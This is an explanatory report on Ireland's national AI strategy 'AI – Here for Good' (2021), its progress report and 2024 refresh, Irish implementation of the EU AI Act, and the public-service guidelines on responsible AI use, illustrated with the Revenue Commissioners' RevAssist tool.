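# Ireland's national AI strategy "AI – Here for Good" (2021) and its 2024 refresh

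## What the 2021 strategy promised and what was done by 2023

The Irish government launched its first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), "AI – Here for Good", on 8 July 2021. The strategy is a work plan for departments and state agencies and does not have the force of law. It consists mostly of numbered tasks meant to bring AI into businesses and public services while keeping the public's trust. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (renamed Enterprise, Tourism and Employment in 2025) leads the work. In November 2024 the government issued a refresh that took account of generative AI, which produces text, images or software on request, and the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI. The government then published guidelines for public servants in May 2025 and a combined digital and AI strategy for the years to 2030 in February 2026.

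All of that lay ahead in 2021. The launch notice, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Taoiseach and Minister Troy launch Government Roadmap for AI in Ireland* (2021), defines AI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions from data. Machines that write or draw do not come into it. (The Taoiseach is the Irish prime minister.)

### From commitment to launch

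The strategy began as one line in *Future Jobs Ireland 2019* (2019), a jobs plan which the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation, as the Enterprise Department was then called, published in March 2019. The jobs plan also listed an industrial strategy and a digital strategy among the policies to deliver. The EU's Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018 had already urged member states to write national plans, with mid-2019 as a loose deadline. By August Ireland was about to miss that deadline, as Keane reported in *Ireland is lagging behind its European neighbours in devising an AI strategy* (2019).

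Ireland also missed its own target dates. In July 2019 the minister told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, to expect a final text by the end of that year. In October the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation was planning a launch in early 2020, according to its *Ministers Humphreys and Breen announce public consultation* (2019), but the launch came well over a year after that.

The department met its own agencies in May 2019 and other departments in June, then consulted the public from 16 October to 7 November. It received 85 answers to an online questionnaire and seven written submissions, which is a small response for a plan about the whole economy. It published them all online with its *Public Consultation on the Development of a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Business groups, agencies and academics had another chance to comment on the nearly finished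 strategy at an online meeting in February 2021, which the department described in *Minister Troy hosts roundtable on the National AI Strategy*.

### Principles, strands and actions

The published strategy ran to 73 pages. Pham (2021), in *"AI: Here for Good" – Ireland releases national AI strategy*, quotes the three principles from the minister's foreword: a human-centric approach to applying AI, openness to new innovations, and good governance that builds trust. Under these come eight strands, or themes, in three groups:

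- Building public trust in AI: society (strand 1) and governance (strand 2).
- Leveraging AI for economic and societal benefit: enterprise (strand 3) and public services (strand 4).
- Enablers for AI: research and innovation (strand 5), skills (strand 6), infrastructure (strand 7) and the implementation of the strategy itself (strand 8).

Each strand has an objective and a list of strategic actions. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's own review, *AI – Here for Good: Progress Report on the National AI Strategy* (2023), reproduces the wording of the actions in its tables. Each action has a verb, a product and, in square brackets, the bodies responsible. For example, "Publish a Standards and Assurance Roadmap for AI" lists the Enterprise Department and the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), and anyone can check whether the NSAI has published the roadmap.

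Many of the actions commit to much less than that, so their reported status needs to be read alongside their wording. Five of the 33 in the tables ask somebody to "consider" something. Two begin with "continue", including an open-ended promise to keep taking part in EU talks about regulation. Only one action, a review of skills needs "in 2021", has a due date in its wording.

The initials in brackets also show which bodies are responsible for the actions. The Enterprise Department, alone or with one of its agencies, is listed first on 14 of the 33. The Department of Further and Higher Education, Research, Innovation and Science is listed first on nine, often with Science Foundation Ireland, then the state's main research funder. The Public Expenditure Department, which is responsible for public service reform, is listed first on four, nearly all of them about government data. Other bodies,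 including the departments for foreign affairs, climate, children and education, are listed first on the remaining six. The Department of the Taoiseach leads on the wider digital strategy and chairs a group of senior officials that follows AI, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The AI strategy had no dedicated budget.

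### What each strand set out to do

Strand 1 aims to build strong public trust in AI as a force for good in society. Its best-known action was appointing an AI Ambassador. In May 2022 the minister, Robert Troy, gave the role to Patricia Scanlon, an entrepreneur who had built AI to help children learn. According to the department's *Minister Troy appoints Ireland's first Artificial Intelligence Ambassador*, Scanlon was to lead a "national conversation" and reassure small firms that were hesitant about the technology. The role ran for a second and final year, to May 2024. For the first year, the department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ambassador Report on first year of activity* lists 20 events, from keynote speeches to a visit to the OECD and UNESCO in Paris, and 13 items of media coverage. Neither this report nor the progress report includes a survey of whether people trusted AI more afterwards.

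The same strand called for a conversation with children and young people. In response, the Enterprise Department and the children's department held a National Youth Assembly on AI in October 2022. Delegates attended workshops and drew up recommendations, which the government promised to consider.

Strand 2, on governance, has the longest list of actions. It aims for an "agile and appropriate" regulatory environment for AI, and much of that depended on the EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation in 2023. The most concrete Irish product was NSAI's *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (2023), published in July of that year. A "Top Team" under the NSAI wrote it with academics, multinationals, start-ups and technology lawyers. Standards give firms something to certify their AI systems against. The roadmap proposed actions to support the EU AI Act's provisions on standards and assurance, as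 The Irish Times reported in *Roadmap for 'safe and ethical' use of AI is published by Government* (2023).

Strand 2 also includes an action to "investigate" regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which firms test AI systems with a regulator's guidance before full release. By 2023, the NSAI was following an EU pilot, and Enterprise Ireland, the agency that supports Irish companies, was looking into a sandbox for financial technology.

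Strand 3, on enterprise, aims to raise productivity through a "step change" in the use of AI by Irish firms. (The target of 75% of enterprises using AI by 2030 comes from the separate national digital strategy of 2022.) One of the two new structures intended to bring about this step change is the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, which advises the government on getting firms to adopt digital technology. Troy launched it on 4 May 2022 with members from Google, Microsoft and IBM, among others, according to Silicon Republic's *Ireland launches enterprise forum to support digital and AI strategies* (2022).

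The other is an AI innovation hub, a first point of contact for businesses that want to start using AI. The government gave this role to CeADAR, an existing state-backed centre for applied AI, which also joined the EU's network of digital innovation hubs with €1.9 million a year. CeADAR trains technical staff and executives, explains AI's practical uses to non-specialists, and offers free or low-cost services to small and medium-sized firms. It was also meant to help companies test AI technologies and judge whether a product is trustworthy.

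Strand 4 also aims for a "step change", this time in the public sector, and has only two actions. Under the longer one, a board for digital government was to consider safeguards, principles for trustworthy AI, the need for AI talent, and how the state buys AI. A working group was drafting the principles by mid-2023, but the finished guidelines did not appear until May 2025. Training had gone further by mid-2023. A university-accredited certificate in AI for public servants had run three times, and a network of about 150 people in 54 public bodies was sharing courses and funding news.

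The department's main example for this strand is a model that predicts which cattle will catch tuberculosis. The agriculture department and IBM built it using 6.8 million test results. The published account lists correct predictions for 10,940 cattle that tested positive and about 2.1 million that tested negative, but it doesn't give the number of wrong predictions, so readers can't work out how accurate the model is. Vets had not yet tried it in a pilot.

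In strand 5, on research, the government wanted a strong Irish base for high-quality and responsible AI work. It planned to map who does what in AI research and innovation, and to look for sectors suited to testbeds, where firms can try out AI under realistic conditions. The launch notice listed the "establishment" of testbeds among the key deliverables, but under the action itself officials would only "identify sectors of opportunity".

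Strand 6 aims to prepare the workforce for AI. Its central product was the skills review, which the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs published in June 2022 with ten recommendations. A minister told the Oireachtas in April 2023 that the Enterprise Department had since set up a group to oversee them. The strand also included an action to set up an expert group that would draw up a plan for getting more women into AI-related careers.

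Strand 7 of the strategy, on infrastructure, covers data, computing power and networks. One action was to open up more government data for training and testing AI, "including by holding an AI Open Data Challenge". In 2023 the national data portal held 14,385 datasets from 136 public bodies, and 93% of the datasets were machine-readable. The department gave no comparable figure for 2021, so the size of any increase is unknown. It also did not mention whether a challenge had taken place.

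### The count in August 2023

The Enterprise Department published the progress report on 9 August 2023, the date that the minister gave to the Oireachtas that November. It has a table for each of the first seven strands and a label for each action: complete, in progress or outstanding. Added up, they come to this:

| Strand | Actions | Complete | In progress | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and society | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
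| 2. Governance | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3. Enterprise | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Public service | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5. Research and innovation | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 6. Skills | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 7. Infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **8** | **24** | **1** |

The government had completed about a quarter of the actions after two years. The mapping of AI research was still outstanding, and the department did not explain why. Strand 8, on implementation, has no table, although a reader would look there for how the government meant to keep the plan on course.

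The eight completed actions were the appointment of the ambassador, the youth conversation, more research funding for AI that serves society, the standards roadmap, membership of the Global Partnership on AI (an international body for responsible AI), the forum, the hub and the skills review. Nearly all of these can be judged by whether they exist. All five "consider" actions were still in progress.

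Completion also depended heavily on which body was responsible. Of the 14 actions that list the Enterprise Department first, seven were complete. Of the other 19, only the research funds run by Science Foundation Ireland were complete. The listing order is only a rough guide to who was in charge, and many of the Enterprise Department's actions were worded in ways that made them easier to complete. Even so, the strategy was meant for the whole government, and the work finished so far was mainly in the Enterprise Department, which wrote it.

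### Do the labels hold up?

The Enterprise Department assigned the labels to its own work and everyone else's, so they need checking against the surrounding text, which does not support some of them.

The department lists the expert group on women in AI careers as "in progress", but says a few pages later that the group "has not yet been established" and points instead to general initiatives for women in science and technology. The action was to establish a group, so "outstanding" would have been the accurate label.

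The action on the forum is marked "complete", but setting up the forum was only the first part of it. The action also called for taking stock of the AI resources that the state offers industry, developing a programme of funding and advice, raising awareness, and developing a national AI cluster or platform to bring multinationals and smaller firms together. On the day of the launch, Silicon Republic described the cluster as the forum's purpose, and the government listed it among the key deliverables. In 2023 the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment was still promising to "evaluate the potential for an AI cluster". AI had also lost its first place on the forum's agenda. At the opening meeting, members asked for the terms of reference to say "digital technologies, including AI" instead of "AI and other digital technologies", according to the minutes in the department's *Enterprise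 Digital Advisory Forum* (2022).

Other labels are defensible but incomplete. The skills review is "complete", though it came out about six months after the end of the year in which it was due, and it was the only action with a deadline. The "in progress" label for the testbeds action looks too harsh, because Enterprise Ireland had already identified financial and educational technology as possible areas for testbeds, which is most of what that action required. Correcting the two clear errors, the women's group and the forum, barely changes the totals, giving seven complete, 24 in progress and two outstanding. The larger problem is that "in progress" covers everything from a working group with a draft to a group that nobody had set up.

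It is also hard to tell what the strategy caused. Much of the evidence under strand 3 is about grants from the Disruptive Technologies Innovation Fund, which had awarded €131.7 million to 39 projects involving AI. The fund is part of the national development plan that began in 2018, and its first calls for proposals came before the strategy, so the projects would probably have gone ahead without it.

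The department explains the low count by saying that the first two years were for "building blocks". It used the phrase for both enterprise and public services, arguing that governance, advice and a hub had to come first and that faster adoption would follow. Dara Calleary, the minister by then, claimed "excellent progress" on the same grounds in the department's *Minister Calleary publishes progress report on National AI Strategy* (2023). The argument is reasonable for enterprise, because firms looking for help with AI had a designated hub in 2023 but not in 2021.

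The explanation that foundations were the priority works much less well elsewhere. The department describes strand 7, on data and infrastructure, as putting the "building blocks" in place, but none of its four actions was complete. The principles for AI in public services and the map of Irish AI research were also foundations, but the principles were still in draft and nobody had made the map. If foundations were the priority, all this work should have been among the first to be finished.

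Outside reaction was mild. eolas Magazine's *AI strategy: Progress comes with need for overhaul* repeated the department's labels for strand 1 and accepted that important first steps were under way, but predicted that new AI rules and guidance would force a rewrite. In August 2023 the department was not planning one. Its priorities for the following year were to influence the EU AI Act, support firms and workers in adopting AI, finish the public service principles and consider what further help the sector might need. It also sought members for a new AI Advisory Council, because generative AI had reached the public and ministers wanted independent advice on it.

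## How the 2024 refresh responded to generative AI and the EU AI Act

Patricia Scanlon, the AI Ambassador, chaired the first meeting of the AI Advisory Council in January 2024. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, and Dara Calleary launched the refreshed strategy on 6 November 2024. In the launch notice, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Refreshed National AI Strategy*, they gave two reasons for the refresh. ChatGPT had set off a "massive acceleration" in the AI available to consumers and businesses, and the limits of regulation were "now clear" because the EU AI Act had entered into force that summer. However, the EU postponed several of the Act's main deadlines in July 2026.

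### What changed from 2021

*Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024), the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's refresh, is 31 pages long, less than half the length of the original. It keeps the subjects of the first seven strands but drops the eighth, on implementation, without replacing it. The refresh contains no timetable and no commitment to another progress report. But each strand now ends with lettered actions, 35 in all, from 1A to 7C, so individual promises are easier to follow than they were in 2021.

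The refresh names a responsible body for every action. The Enterprise Department is listed first for 13 actions, and two of its agencies, Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland (which attracts foreign investment), are listed first for three more. Together that is roughly the same share as in 2021. The Public Expenditure Department is listed first for seven, six of them in the public service strand. No action has its own due date. The closest is a remark that Enterprise Ireland's next five-year plan, which is to give more weight to AI, will start in 2025.

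The 2024 refresh dropped some of the 2021 commitments that were running late in 2023. Its 35 actions do not include the map of Irish AI research, the open data challenge or the expert group on women in AI careers. Women's participation appears only as one aspect of a skills study. Strand 7 no longer has any action on data, although the text calls existing datasets "critical" for AI and refers to a future data strategy for the public service. The refresh strengthened the 2021 commitment on regulatory sandboxes, from an action to "investigate" them to an action to "establish" one.

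Action 1A is to support the AI Advisory Council, whose members advise ministers and speak to the public about AI. By the department's count, members had taken part in hundreds of events, interviews and panels by late 2024. The government had also asked the Council to examine how AI will affect work, and action 3A lists the Council among the bodies responsible for a study of the economy. Action 1A does not oblige ministers to respond to the Council's advice or to explain why they reject it.

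### Generative AI, firms and jobs

The department describes the release of the first widely available chat interface to a large language model, in November 2022, as a "step change" in how accessible and useful general-purpose AI is. It expects generative AI to affect the way many firms operate and compete, and it counts falling behind competitors among the risks to firms. It also accepts that businesses may struggle to see where the technology could help them because it is changing so fast.

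Under action 3A, the department is to commission research on how AI, including generative AI, could affect key sectors, with examples of use in each sector and policy recommendations. Under action 3C, it is to run a national campaign with business groups to tell small and medium-sized firms about the benefits of AI and the help available.

Much of that help already existed. Under Grow Digital, the main scheme for small firms, a business assesses its own digital capability on a free online portal and receives a scorecard with suggested improvements. It can then apply for a voucher from its Local Enterprise Office, the state's advice centre for small businesses. The offices had recently doubled the voucher to €5,000 and opened it to all businesses with up to 50 employees, whether or not they export. The voucher can pay for AI, but also for online booking, stock control, payroll software or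 cyber security, so a count of vouchers would not measure how many small firms took up AI.

The refresh also describes a more specialised nine-month programme at CeADAR, the national AI hub, which was to mentor 12 AI companies in 2024/25. Action 3F is to "examine options" for turning CeADAR into a larger national centre, with no commitment to expand it.

The department writes that AI is likely to affect about a third of employment in Ireland, and that in many cases it will complement workers instead of replacing them. It cites work by the European Central Bank, the International Labour Organisation and the International Monetary Fund, but concedes that much of the research so far does not capture the likely effect of generative AI. It adds that workers will need new skills before AI can complement what they do.

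The planned response looks small compared with that estimate. The Expert Group on Future Skills Needs is to update its 2022 study (action 6A), the Enterprise Department is to take part in an OECD study of small firms (6B), and the further education department is to "expand the range" of training (6E). The refresh lists 528 places on AI courses under two national schemes. Skillnet Ireland, the state's business training agency, reaches more than 13,400 workers a year, but that figure covers training in digital skills generally, not just AI. Action 6E has no target for the number of AI course places or the number of workers reached.

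By October 2026 the government's tone on jobs had changed. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, was "cautiously optimistic" but expected that in some areas "it won't take as many humans", according to The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026). Her remark makes the sector and skills studies more important than they looked in 2024, even though it is not a forecast, because they were the two actions that could have shown which workers were most exposed.

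### The risk tiers and the promise of few duties

In the refresh, the department sorts uses of AI into the EU AI Act's risk tiers as follows:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the Act bans these uses. The examples are social scoring and criminal profiling.
- **High risk:** the Act allows these uses if firms meet set requirements. The examples are recruitment and decisions on access to credit or health insurance.
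- **Medium risk:** these uses also carry requirements, but the refresh has no examples.
- **Minimal or no risk:** the Act adds no duties. The examples include transcription, marketing tools, accounting and scheduling.

The department concludes from this that the Act will place "few, or no, obligations" on most businesses that use AI to become more productive. This is fair for typical office software, but a small firm could easily use AI in ways that do carry obligations. A shop that uses AI to screen job applicants is using it for a high-risk purpose. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website comes under the transparency rules, which cover what the refresh calls medium risk. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's later guide, *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, gives chatbots and deepfakes as examples. The refresh doesn't mention those rules when it advertises CeADAR's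 training in how to build a chatbot.

It also leaves out a duty that applied to every firm using AI at work, whatever the risk. From February 2025, firms had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty in July 2026, and firms now have to take measures that support staff AI literacy.

The refresh's largest omission is the Act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the large models that can do many different tasks and on which products such as ChatGPT run. These duties have been in force since August 2025, but the refresh does not describe them, which is odd for a document written largely because of generative AI. The gap matters less for Irish regulators than for Irish firms, because the European Commission enforces this part of the Act. A firm that builds a product on another company's model may need information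 from that company to meet its own obligations. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) explains that, since 31 July 2026, a firm that cannot get this information has been able to complain to the Commission.

Action 2B promised a campaign to make firms aware of what the Act means for them. In June 2026, Kitson (2026) wrote in *Ireland's AI Office is five weeks away* that most businesses had no idea what the new regulator would mean. This is a journalist's judgement that a survey of firms would need to confirm.

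Action 2C is to carry out the NSAI's roadmap on AI standards. The refresh says developers and users of AI will have to comply with these standards, which overstates their legal force. The Act sets the binding requirements, and the standards give providers of high-risk systems a way to meet them. The European standards were also late, which limited what any Irish body could do under 2C.

### Was Ireland a leader in implementing the Act?

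Action 2A is to "ensure Ireland is a leader" in implementing the Act. The refresh doesn't say how to judge this, but a deadline in EU law provides one test. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to legislate for penalties and designate the competent authorities that supervise the Act. Ireland designated its authorities on time but missed the deadline for penalties by almost a year.

The government announced eight authorities on 5 March 2025. At the start of July, ICCL Enforce (2025), a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, urged the minister to hurry and warned that Ireland's poor record of enforcing technology law was likely to continue. The government gave the March decision legal effect on 29 July, four days before the deadline. Matheson's *Ireland adopts distributed model for AI oversight* counts Ireland among the first six member states to reach that stage. By mid-September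 the number of authorities had grown to 15, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025).

The government then overstated Ireland's readiness to enforce the rules, describing it as one of the few member states that were fully ready (Euronews, 2025). In May 2026 officials were still preparing the law that would give the regulators the powers they needed, and the planned AI Office had only a skeleton staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*.

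The government published the bill for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 on 17 June 2026, and the president signed it on 21 July. The Act has 139 sections, and the Oireachtas passed it without amendment, which Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) calls somewhat unusual. It came into operation on 31 July, almost 18 months after the EU's bans on unacceptable uses of AI began to apply.

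The Irish law adds no duties for firms, as Smyth stressed in the parliamentary debate reported in Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). It does add enforcement. A regulator can start with a compliance notice, go on to prohibit or seize a product, and finally seek a fine or a prosecution, with an independent adjudicator and the courts as checks. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

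### Fifteen regulators and one office

Ireland chose to spread this work over existing regulators instead of creating a new one. An August editorial in The Irish Times (2026) described the country as "spreading the burden widely". The regulators include the Data Protection Commission, the Workplace Relations Commission, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, and the Central Bank, which supervises AI in financial services. The government argues that these bodies already know their sectors. The risk is that they will interpret the same law differently, or that a firm will not know whom to ask.

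The government set up the AI Office of Ireland, an independent statutory body, on 31 July 2026 to address that problem. The Office coordinates the regulators, gives them access to shared technical experts and acts as the single point of contact for the public and the European Commission. It must also promote AI. Its first chief executive is Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The government appointed a chairwoman and board in early August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The Office is separate from the Commission's own AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

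The Irish Office opened just as the EU was changing the timetable. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates now stand like this:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
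| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

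The EU's reasons for the changes included late standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Ireland's year-long delay over penalties is an example of the delays in oversight. The changes also left Irish law incomplete again, and the government promised further legislation for autumn 2026 to cover them.

### The sandbox

Action 3H is to establish a regulatory sandbox that encourages innovation, gives investors legal certainty and helps regulators learn. It was one of the headline measures at the launch, but the EU AI Act already required every member state to have one running by August 2026.

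The refresh gave the task to the Enterprise Department, Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland. It has since passed to the AI Office, which is to run the sandbox for start-ups and smaller firms. The 2026 Act provides the legal basis, including for tests under real conditions. In July 2026, five years after the original strategy, Smyth still described the sandbox as a future task for the Office. Ireland's new EU deadline is August 2027, according to CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the refresh sets no earlier date.

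### Promises that a reader can check

About a third of the 35 actions name a specific output that a reader could check for. The table lists the main such actions outside the public service and what each requires, but not whether the responsible bodies have delivered it.

| Action | Product | First body named | What the wording requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A | Study of AI's effects on key sectors | Enterprise Department | Commissioned research with examples of use and recommendations |
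| 3C | AI campaign for small and medium-sized firms | Enterprise Department | A national campaign, run with business groups |
| 3H | Regulatory sandbox | Enterprise Department | A working scheme |
| 5A | National AI Research Nexus | Further education and research department | A shared identity for AI research centres, including through agreements between them |
| 6A | New edition of the 2022 skills study | Expert Group on Future Skills Needs | An updated study |
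| 6C | AI guidelines for teachers and school leaders | Education department | Guidelines; the department need only "consider" changes to the curriculum |
| 7A | Review of high-performance computing | Further education and research department | A finished review and action on its recommendations |
| 7C | Assessment of cybersecurity risks from AI | National Cyber Security Centre | An assessment with options to reduce the risks |

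Even these eight actions vary in how much they require. Action 7A is the strictest because it can be met only if someone acts on the review. The department could claim 3A as complete on the day it signs a contract with researchers, much as it marked the enterprise forum "complete" in 2023 when most of the work remained. Action 7C does not require the cyber security centre to publish anything, so outsiders may never be able to tell whether it was done well. The refresh sets no due date for any of the eight, so none can be judged late under the strategy.

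### The case for the refresh and the case against

Burke and Calleary defended the refresh as building on "solid foundations" while balancing innovation with regulation. This is partly fair, since businesses and agencies that had organised themselves around the 2021 strands did not have to start again, and the strategy could now refer to the EU AI Act as enacted law instead of a proposal under negotiation. The law firm Pinsent Masons was also favourable. In *Ireland's national AI strategy refresh*, it credits policies such as the strategy for Ireland's sixth place in a Stanford University ranking of AI activity per head. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because a small country that hosts many large technology companies is likely to do well on a per-head measure, and the companies had reasons to be there before 2021.

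The case against the actions is that their wording makes it hard to tell what would count as failure. Two begin with "continue", two with "promote" and two with "raise awareness", and officials could report progress on any of these after holding one meeting or sending one newsletter. The actions could include numerical targets even if, as the department might argue, some of the work is continuous and the state should not stop funding doctoral students just to give an action an end date. The refresh records that one research centre, Insight, produced more than 1,000 PhD graduates in ten years, but action 6D commits the state to "continued funding of PhD graduates" without giving a number.

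## How a public body should decide on and use AI

The most visible result of the 2024 refresh's public service actions, 4A to 4F, is the "Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Service", which the Public Expenditure Department launched on 8 May 2025. The guidelines are for the whole public service, which, according to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025), includes civil servants, state agencies, and staff in education, healthcare and the justice system.

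### The rules before May 2025

The first advice, from the National Cyber Security Centre, was cautious. A minister told the Oireachtas in October 2023 that, under the centre's guidance on generative AI, public bodies should adopt new technology only for a clearly defined business need and after a risk assessment. The minister's officials had no access at work to the application in question.

A working group was meanwhile drafting broader rules. Its members came from government departments, the Defence Forces, the NSAI and the state's procurement office, and included outside AI experts, according to an earlier reply to the Oireachtas. On 9 January 2024 the government approved the group's interim guidelines and instructed that all AI tools in the public service should comply with seven requirements (*Government commits to using trustworthy AI in the Public Service*, 2024). An expert group set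 up by the European Commission had written the requirements. *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI in the Public Service* (2024) uses "must comply" instead of "should comply", but sets no penalty for a body that doesn't.

| Requirement | What it asks of an official |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Keep a person in a position to supervise the system, and let the people it affects make informed decisions |
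| Technical robustness and safety | Check that results are accurate and reproducible, and have a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Protect personal data, check its quality and control who has access |
| Transparency | Tell people that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are; be able to trace and explain its decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Look for unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities and involve those it affects |
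| Societal and environmental well-being | Consider the effects on society and the environment, including on future generations |
| Accountability | Establish who answers for the results, allow audits and give people a way to seek redress |

The interim guidelines also contain some firmer rules. Where AI supports a decision in a high-risk context, a human must make the final decision. Staff must always review AI-generated material for sense and accuracy. The user manual must name a contact for ethical problems, and senior managers should sign off on written tests of the system's ethics. A public body that buys a system can't pass responsibility for its trustworthiness to the supplier.

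The interim guidelines could mislead an official by saying that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "permission must be sought" to use personal data. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases, and public bodies more often rely on a task that legislation gives them. An official should therefore establish which basis applies before drafting a consent form.

### The four tools in order of use

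The 2025 guidelines run to 84 pages and build on the January 2024 commitment, according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish government publishes new AI guidelines for public sector workers*. The Department of Public Expenditure's *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI* (2025) lists four tools in them: principles, a decision framework, a planning canvas and lifecycle guidance. The interim guidelines already contain many of the checks an official needs at each step.

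The principles come first because they apply to every use of AI. They cover the same topics as the seven requirements. An official can use them early to reject a bad design, such as a system that no staff member could overrule.

The decision framework is for evaluating a possible use of AI, including whether AI suits the problem. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence already in use in many parts of public service* (2025) lists the kinds of task suitable for AI under the guidelines: categorising data, detecting anomalies, predicting outcomes from past data, tailoring services and improving communication. If applicants make mistakes because a form is confusing, rewriting the form may be better than using AI.

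The official also needs to judge the risk at this point. Under the interim guidelines, a use is likely to be high risk if its output could affect either of the following:

- fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination, safety or a fair trial
- well-being, including health, education, job quality and the environment.

The interim guidelines also list high-risk contexts from the draft EU AI Act, including access to public services and benefits, recruitment, policing and border control. A high-risk use can still go ahead, but the official should get expert advice first. In 2024, officials could ask the AI Advisory Council for this advice through its secretariat in the Enterprise Department.

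The Responsible AI Canvas is for the planning stage, once the body has decided that AI is worth trying. The interim guidelines suggest what a plan has to settle:

- What ethical requirements go into the specification?
- Which subject experts will help to design the system?
- Whom will the body consult about possible bias?
- Does the use of data comply with the GDPR and intellectual property law?
- Can the team tell when the results are wrong, and correct them?
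- Has the body assessed the cyber security risks?

*Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service*, an entry in a catalogue of such documents from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, divides an AI system's life into six stages and records that the Irish guidelines cover all of them: planning and design; collecting and processing data; building or adopting the system and validating it; running and monitoring it; evaluating it; and ending its use. At the validation stage, a body that builds its own system should test it on data that represents the full range of likely users, while a body that buys one should evaluate its accuracy and bias before using it.

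### Free chatbots and approved tools

The department advises staff against using free generative AI tools, which would include the free versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The guidelines say these tools "lack suitable management and oversight", as quoted in RTÉ's *Government publishes new AI guidelines for public service*. The interim guidelines explain that most generative AI runs on public cloud systems, where a public body has little control over what its staff type in, and that other people, including criminals, may later see it.

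The objection is therefore to the lack of control, not to the company that made the model. The same model could be acceptable under a contract that protects the public body's data and lets the body manage who uses the tool. An official paying for a personal subscription would not by itself solve the problem.

RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?* explains that staff may use an approved tool to produce first drafts. The Journal also lists translation, policy analysis, website chatbots and algorithms for decision-making as uses of AI. A person still needs to read a draft report carefully. The body should also be open with the public when it uses AI, which PRII's *New AI guidelines for public service* (2025) highlights for public relations staff.

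This advice works only if staff have an approved tool. When James Geoghegan, a member of parliament, asked departments about AI, some were still a long way from having one. The Department of Defence was not exploring any AI tools but was keeping the matter under review, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government criticised for not doing more to roll out AI*. Officials without an approved tool can either do without AI or ignore the advice and use a free chatbot, which is easy to do.

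### A worked example: Revenue's RevAssist

Staff at the tax authority, the Revenue Commissioners, use a large language model called RevAssist to answer questions. According to eolas Magazine, Revenue introduced it in June 2024, almost a year before the 2025 guidelines, so applying the four tools to it is retrospective. Global Government Forum's *The tAIxman* describes what appears to be the same system under the name "Revenue helper". The system draws on material that Revenue has selected, links its answers to their sources and is available to all 7,000 staff.

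In the table, answers marked "documented" come from these two accounts. Answers marked "illustrative" are examples of sound replies, not a record of what Revenue did.

| Tool | Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Does a person stay in control? | Yes. Staff deal with the taxpayer and can check the linked sources. | Documented |
| Principles | Do taxpayers know that AI is involved? | Revenue's contact page tells them that staff may use it. | Illustrative |
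| Decision framework | What is the problem? | Staff need reliable information while answering queries online and by phone. | Documented |
| Decision framework | Would something simpler do? | Revenue compares the model with an improved search engine on the same material. | Illustrative |
| Decision framework | Is the use high risk? | Probably not while it explains tax rules. Revenue must ask again if it starts to recommend who gets a refund. | Illustrative |
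| Canvas | What information does it use? | Material that Revenue has selected. | Documented |
| Canvas | What do staff need? | Training, including in how to verify answers. | Documented |
| Canvas | Who is responsible? | A named senior manager, with a separate contact for ethical concerns. | Illustrative |
| Lifecycle guidance | How does Revenue test it? | Experienced staff mark its answers to several hundred past queries. | Illustrative |
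| Lifecycle guidance | How does it go into use? | A pilot first, then the whole organisation. | Documented |
| Lifecycle guidance | Who keeps it accurate? | A team updates the material after each budget and checks a sample of answers every month. | Illustrative |
| Lifecycle guidance | When does it end? | Revenue withdraws it if errors pass a set limit, and staff go back to ordinary search. | Illustrative |

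The documented answers mostly cover what the tool does and how Revenue introduced it. The answers on testing, monitoring and retirement are all illustrative. Revenue may well have done this work, but an outsider would need to see it before judging whether RevAssist meets the requirements.

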